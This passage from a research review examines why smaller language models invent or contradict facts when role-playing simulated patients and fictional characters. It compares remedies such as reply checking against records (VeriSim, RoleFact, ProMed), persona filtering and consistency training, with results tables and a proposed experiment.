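| Grid, current observation | 10.0% | 34.9% | 24.9 |
| Grid, earlier observations | 17.2% | 39.0% | 21.8 |
| Computer record, current observation | 35.2% | 61.9% | 26.7 |
| Computer record, earlier observations | 34.3% | 57.4% | 23.1 |

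The smaller model was at least as far behind on current observations as on earlier ones. This suggests that poor memory was not its main weakness, since poor memory should have widened the gap on earlier observations. The grid provides a clearer comparison than the computer records, where even a question about a current value came with a long text.

A third setting used chess. For the memory questions, the researchers removed the board, so the model had to follow a long sequence of moves and report on captures. Reasoning reduced GPT-5.5's error rate on these questions from 85.4% to zero. GPT-5.4 mini's error rate fell only from 83.3% to 75.0%, although reasoning cut its errors about a visible position from 49.3% to 7.3%. The moves of an ordinary game take up only a few hundred tokens, so the difficulty is probably in updating the position rather than in the amount of text.

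Liu and colleagues describe similar failures in the grid. When objects drifted along a river, models often repeated the positions listed on an old notice board instead of working out where the objects had moved. A model playing a patient who corrects one of her earlier answers must also keep track of a change. If it loses track, it might return to the first answer ten questions later, even though the correction is still in the context.

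Poor tracking of a patient's earlier answers can't explain much of the difference in *PatientSim*'s contradiction rates, because those rates leave out most conflicts between the patient's own answers. It could explain some of the small models' lower plausibility ratings.

A long input can lower performance even when retrieval is perfect, as the title of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) states. A small model might therefore have trouble with the length of an interview even if it overlooks nothing in the profile.

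### Drift in longer conversations

Conversations in companion apps and games can be much longer than a medical interview. The persona stays the same length, so its share of the input shrinks as the dialogue grows. At the end of an average *PatientSim* interview, the prompt still makes up half or more of the tokens. If the conversation continued at the same pace for 100 rounds, that share would fall below about 20%.

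One explanation for persona drift, the gradual loss of an assigned character, is that each new exchange draws some of the model's attention away from the persona. The newer text may also match the current question better. The model then continues from the recent dialogue, which may contain little of the character. An invented detail that the character often repeats could gain influence in the same way, while a profile line that nobody has asked about could lose it.

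Length can't be the only cause of drift, however. In the long conversations that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested, models drifted further from their personas when given ordinary requests than when given interview questions. Ordinary requests, such as those for recipes, add text that resembles a normal chatbot conversation, while interview questions keep bringing up the persona. Larger models drifted less, which fits the claim that they use long inputs better, though the scores didn't count contradictions.

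To help the model keep the patient's personality, PatientSim's prompt follows the profile and the rules with a reminder of the patient's personality, command of English, memory and degree of confusion, but not the medical facts. The reminder could help a small model stay in character while it still gets a date or a medicine wrong, but Kyung and colleagues didn't test the prompt without it.

### An experiment that could decide

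Researchers could test the long-input explanation by giving Llama 3.1 8B and 70B the same patient persona and changing only the length of the input. The shortest version might be 300 tokens, containing only the relevant facts and a line of instructions. Longer versions, up to 32K tokens, would add either unrelated material or further details about the patient, which would act as distractors. The researchers would also place the tested fact at the beginning, middle or end of the input.

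Researchers would then ask the model about each fact in two ways. In one copy of the conversation, the model would answer as an ordinary assistant when asked whether the profile lists a penicillin allergy. In another, it would play the patient while a doctor asked whether she had ever reacted badly to an antibiotic. In each condition, half of the questions should repeat the profile's wording and half should avoid it, so that an effect of wording isn't mistaken for an effect of role-play.

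| Cause of the contradictions | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Difficulty with long inputs | Errors increase with length for both direct and in-character questions, and faster in the small model |
| Weak instruction following in role-play | The small model answers direct questions correctly but makes errors in character, even with 300 tokens |
| Typical associations | Errors occur mainly when the patient is unusual for her age or illness |
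| Losing track of the conversation | Errors occur mainly when the patient's earlier answers added or changed a fact |

Parts of this design could follow *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which adapts *NoLiMa* to inputs of 10,000 to one million characters and requires models to cite the sentences that support their answers. If a model playing a patient answered wrongly but cited the correct line when asked for evidence afterwards, that would suggest it hadn't missed the information. The paper also has a condition in which one of the hidden statements conflicts with general knowledge. A similar condition with unusual patients would help separate the effect of associations from that of length.

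The experiment would need more data than *PatientSim*. At the contradiction rates Kyung and colleagues observed, 4.4 and 3.0 per 100 information sentences for the two Llama 3.1 models, the number of sentences required from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

This comes to about 2,850 sentences, or 80 to 90 interviews per model, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that the difference grows with length would take a larger sample. Researchers could reduce the sample needed by asking mostly about facts that models are likely to get wrong.

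An easier check would use interviews like those in *PatientSim*, where the judge labels every sentence in order. If long inputs cause the errors, the small model's disadvantage should increase as the conversation grows. The comparison would have to match questions by topic, since doctors tend to ask about symptoms first and family history later.

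## Reducing invention without a larger model

A developer who can't afford a 70B model can tell the model not to invent facts, check each reply before the user sees it, restrict what the model uses from training, or train it to stay consistent. Each remedy acts on a particular cause, so its results also help explain the errors. If a plain instruction stopped the inventions, for example, the main cause would be the lack of such an instruction.

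### Instructions not to invent

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios. Most of the participants had a chatbot's help. In a follow-up, GPT-4o replaced the participants. Its prompt included the warning "Do not generate any new symptoms or knowledge, otherwise you will be penalized."

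The follow-up measured how well the simulated participants assessed their scenarios, not how much they made up, so it doesn't show whether the warning worked. It does suggest that a simulated patient can be unrealistic without adding anything to the script, for instance by reporting it too completely, which such a warning doesn't address. In 16 of 30 human conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, compared with less than 34.5% for people using the same chatbots.

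*MoBayes* provides some evidence on whether models obey such instructions. In this system, a statistical program chooses the doctor's questions and updates the probability of each disease. A language model words the questions and converts the patient's answers into data. GPT-5.4 nano plays the patient and is told to express uncertainty about anything the profile doesn't list.

The researchers tested six language models in the doctor's role on the same 50 cases, then examined the system's 83 wrong final diagnoses. In 41 of them (49%), the system had recorded more than two false "yes" answers about features missing from the patient's profile. Failed interviews averaged 3.5 such answers and successful ones 1.3, so the system could often reach the right diagnosis despite one or two.

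A false "yes" can come from the patient, a badly worded question or a misread answer, and the analysis doesn't separate these. The patient model was the same throughout, but the share of failed interviews with more than two false answers ranged from 6 of 17 to 6 of 9, depending on which model played the doctor. With such small numbers this could be chance, but it may also mean that the patient wasn't the only source of error. The researchers chose the cut-off of two because it separated failed interviews from successful ones, so part of the association results from that choice. They didn't run the same cases with a patient that never invents, so it isn't known how much the patient's inventions reduced diagnostic accuracy.

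### Checking each reply against the record

The patient prompt in *VeriSim* also forbids invented medical facts. Because the model may not follow the prompt, the system checks every reply before the doctor sees it. If the woman with chest pain is about to say, "They took out my gallbladder ten years ago," the system checks that claim first.

1. Llama 3.1 70B drafts this reply from the patient's record, the conversation so far and a description of her manner, such as a poor memory. The model doesn't receive her diagnosis.
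2. The same model, with a new prompt, splits the draft into single medical claims, here "patient had her gallbladder removed". It discards feelings, filler and other non-medical content.
3. Search software looks up each claim in an index of about 100,000 medical terms and returns the five closest. The index includes everyday synonyms, marks which terms belong to this patient's record and lists related facts, such as what a drug treats.
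4. The model compares the claims with these terms and the full record. A claim passes if it matches the record or is closely related to it, so a patient on metoprolol may mention her "blood pressure pill". Vague remarks such as "I feel weird" also pass. The model then looks for conflicts with earlier answers and for changes in age, sex or occupation.
5. If anything fails, the model writes a new reply, with feedback that names the false claim and lists the correct entries from the record. After two failed retries, the software substitutes a line such as "I'm not sure, can you ask me something else?"

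The model can still give the woman two daughters, because step 2 discards non-medical claims, but it can't give her a new symptom, even one that fits her profile. *VeriSim* therefore counts plausible medical inventions as hallucinations.

The table compares the full system with two simpler versions. The second row is calculated from a separate consistency score, which also covers contradictions and changes in the patient's basic details.

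| | No check | Prompt-based check, without the index | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 24.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |
| Other inconsistencies only | 8.3% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Realism (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 4.11 | 4.05 |

The paper describes these percentages as shares of replies in one place and shares of conversations in another, so the differences between columns are more informative than the rates themselves. The prompt-based check removed about 70% of the other inconsistencies but only about a quarter of the hallucinations. A model rereading its own reply can detect a contradiction with something the patient said earlier, but it has to check the record to detect a made-up symptom that fits the illness and contradicts nothing.

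On 200 claims labelled by two clinicians, the full check caught 71 of 79 fabrications and wrongly rejected 5 of 121 true claims. The fabrications it missed resembled something in the record, such as a drug of the same class as one the patient takes. If it also missed 10% of fabrications in conversation, about 2.4% would remain, rather than the 6.7% observed. Either the check misses more in conversation, or the LLM judge that scored the conversations used a broader definition of fabrication.

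The retries partly test the long-input explanation. The first retry corrected only 23% of the flagged claims, although the model had just received feedback naming its mistake and giving the correct entries. If the model had invented facts mainly because it overlooked a line in a long prompt, this reminder should have worked more often. The second retry corrected another 74%, and the substitute line replaced the remaining 3%. *VeriSim* doesn't explain why the second retry worked so much better. The test used a 70B model, and a small model might respond differently.

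Another comparison varied only the patient's manner. With the full check in place, 99.6% of utterances agreed with the record when the patient communicated perfectly, compared with 93.3% when she had two severe communication problems. The instructions for these problems add only a few sentences to the prompt, so the extra errors probably came from playing a difficult patient rather than from a longer prompt. A model told to be confused may add "my leg hurts too" because that sounds like a confused person.

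*ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests a trained AI doctor with a simulated patient, and adds a simpler checker to one version of that patient. The patient model receives a list of facts and is supposed to say "I don't know" when they don't contain the answer. The checker checks whether each reply addresses the doctor's question and whether the facts support it. If a reply fails either check, the patient model receives an explanation of the problem and tries again until its reply passes both.

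Ding and colleagues had an LLM judge score 500 replies from each version of the patient. With Qwen3 32B, the checker reduced unsupported replies from 38 to 14, a drop of 4.8 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 7.5). Replies that missed the question rose from 22 to 28, which could easily be chance. The judge used the same two criteria as the checker, so some improvement was to be expected. The judge also didn't distinguish harmless inventions from contradictions.

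The AI doctor answered 59.1% of US medical exam questions correctly when its patient had the checker and 56.2% when it didn't. The gain on Chinese questions was under one percentage point, and chance could account for both differences.

Checking also takes time and computing power. A reply in *VeriSim* needs at least three runs of the model, compared with one for an unchecked reply, and each retry adds more. All of these runs used a 70B model. A medical school that wants to save money by using an 8B model as the patient would have to find out whether an 8B model can also do the checking.

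### Filtering a life story before the conversation

Developers can also check the persona for contradictions before anyone talks to it. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) used models to generate about 40,000 life stories for opinion surveys. The models, which had no training beyond pre-training, answered a series of open-ended interview questions as an imaginary American. Such models easily contradict their earlier answers. For example, the person might have grown up in California in one answer but always lived in another state in a later one.

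A second model, such as GPT-4o, checked each answer and rejected it if it contradicted earlier answers or contained stray material like computer code or another speaker's lines. The software then generated a new answer to replace the rejected one. The filter did not reject answers for their opinions or other content.

Kang and colleagues gave the finished stories to Mistral Small, a 24B model, and asked the personas how they thought supporters of the other US party saw them. They compared the answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to shift to match another. Filtering reduced the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

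That is a large gain for a check that runs only once per persona. But the filter removed stray code as well as contradictions, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from removing contradictions. The experiment measured how closely the personas matched real groups, and a persona that matches its group well could still contradict its own story during a conversation.

The distance also fell as the average story grew from 598 to 2,107 words, so a 24B model could apparently use the extra text. In the election experiment by Li and colleagues, by contrast, each layer of model-written detail moved the personas further from real voters. Kang and colleagues argue that the later training of chatbots makes their characters more alike and more liberal, so they used models without that training. They also matched the personas to the people in the original survey by age, education, party and other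 traits.

### Limiting what the model uses from training

A checker for an established character has to deal with parametric knowledge, which helps some replies and harms others. Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024) proposed RoleFact, an early method for this, in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*.

The software first retrieves relevant scenes from the film or play, and the model drafts a reply. The model then splits the draft into single facts and compares each with the scenes. Facts that the scenes support stay in the reply. For any other fact, the software asks the model m times whether the story supports it. If the model says yes k times, the fact stays only if

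k/m ≥ t,

where t is a confidence threshold. Sadeq and colleagues set t to 0.6, so if the software asked ten times, the model would have to say yes at least six times. Finally, the model rewrites the reply without the rejected facts.

They evaluated the method with two kinds of test. Adversarial questions mix fictional worlds, for example by asking Anakin Skywalker from *Star Wars* about his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek*. Other tasks place the character at a certain point in the story. For example, a first-year Harry Potter shouldn't mention the Patronus charm, which he learns later. The table gives the results for two of the three models.

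| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with RoleFact | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with RoleFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported facts, adversarial questions | 50% | 62% | 61% | 72% |
| Premature facts per 100 replies, questions about a scene | 29.6 | 17.1 | 26.5 | 14.7 |
| Premature facts per 100 replies, continuing a dialogue | 65.3 | 41.7 | 57.2 | 38.5 |

With RoleFact, GPT-3.5's share of supported facts rose by 18% in relative terms, and premature facts fell by 44% in questions about a scene and by 33% in dialogue. The number of supported facts per adversarial reply hardly changed, from 3.8 to 3.7, so the model wasn't just saying less. A stricter version, which kept only facts found in the retrieved scenes, did worse. It gave 2.8 supported facts per reply, and only 65% of its facts were supported. People rated its imitation of the character's speech at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for RoleFact.

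Sadeq and colleagues also removed the names from the prompts to make the story harder for the model to recognize, and the share of supported facts fell from 72% to 56%. In these tests, parametric knowledge evidently prevents more errors than it causes, which is why using a threshold works better than banning that knowledge altogether.

RoleFact, however, has the model check whether the story supports a fact, but not whether the character knows it yet. A model with high confidence in a fact about the Patronus charm could therefore leave it in first-year Harry's reply, which may explain many of the premature facts that remained. The method also helps little with a synthesized character. The training text contains no story about the woman with chest pain, so the model's confidence that her father had a heart attack would reflect only how typical such a family history is.

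*VeriSim* later also split replies into claims, but it checks each claim against the patient's record instead of relying on the model's confidence. For characters whose knowledge ends at a set date, the stricter prompt that Bai and colleagues tried also limits what the model uses from training, but it lowers accuracy somewhat. Asking a model whether the character would know something isn't a safe substitute, because *CHARM* found that models often break limits they can recognize.

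### Training for consistency

Unlike prompts and checkers, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, making replies that earn higher scores more likely. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues used it to train models that played patients, students and conversation partners. They scored whether each line fitted the persona, whether the character's lines agreed with one another, and whether the character gave stable answers to questions about itself. The training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

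This kind of training targets contradictions, so it may not reduce invention. It doesn't penalize a character for inventing a father with a heart attack, as long as the character keeps to the story. A model could also score well by saying little, so developers would have to check that the characters still give useful answers.

Extra training for role-play did not reduce CoSER-70B's errors on FURINA-Bench. The behavior rewarded in training probably matters more than whether a model has had this extra training.

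### Fuller profiles and a record of inventions

A developer can also reduce invention by writing a longer profile. Suppose 30% of a student's questions to a simulated patient fall outside its profile. At the rates Holderried and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 (56% of answers made up outside the profile and 1% within it), the model would make up about 17.5% of all answers. If a longer profile halved the share of uncovered questions, that figure would drop to about 9%.

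Someone still has to invent the added details, but the case's author can review them in advance, and every student then meets the same patient. A small model may overlook some of these details, since Llama 3.1 8B already lost much of its accuracy on *NoLiMa* at 2,000 tokens. A much longer profile might therefore replace some inventions with contradictions, and a developer would have to count both to know whether it had helped.

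The software could keep a short list of details that the model invents during the conversation and include it in the prompt for every later reply. After the woman mentions her father, it would add "father: heart attack at 60". In a 15-question interview, the model can already read her earlier answer, so the list would mainly make the detail easier to find. In a companion app, where the conversation about a sister may be months old, the list might be the only mention of her left in the prompt.

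A record like this can also preserve mistakes, as GPT-5.5's written memory did in the pilot by Sun and colleagues. It would be safer to store invented details separately from the original profile and to update them when the character openly corrects herself.

There is little direct evidence that running records help. *VeriSim* compares each reply with the patient's earlier answers, but its published comparisons don't test that step separately from the check against the medical record. The filter that Kang and colleagues used also compares new answers with earlier ones, but it does so before the persona is put to use.

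### Small models with support against larger ones without it

Results for other kinds of support do allow a comparison with larger models.

| Support and measure | Smaller model alone | Smaller model with support | Larger or stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage replies (Jiang and colleagues), factual consistency from 1 to 5 | Qwen2.5 7B: 3.795 | 3.918 | Qwen2.5 72B: 3.896 |
| RoleFact, supported facts on adversarial questions | Llama 3 8B: 50% | 62% | GPT-3.5: 61% |
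| Checker with retries (Ding and colleagues), supported replies | Qwen3 32B: 92.4% | 97.2% | Qwen2.5 72B: 92.4%; GPT-5: 96.8% |

In each case the supported model caught up with the one without support. Jiang and colleagues' result is the most useful for judging size, because both models belong to the same family and one has ten times as many parameters. The other comparisons are less clear. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of GPT-3.5 or GPT-5, and the lead over GPT-5 is two replies out of 500. Qwen3 32B belongs to a newer generation than Qwen2.5 72B and had already matched it without the checker.

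RoleFact also helped the larger model, GPT-3.5, which rose to 72%, ten points above Llama 3 8B with the same method.
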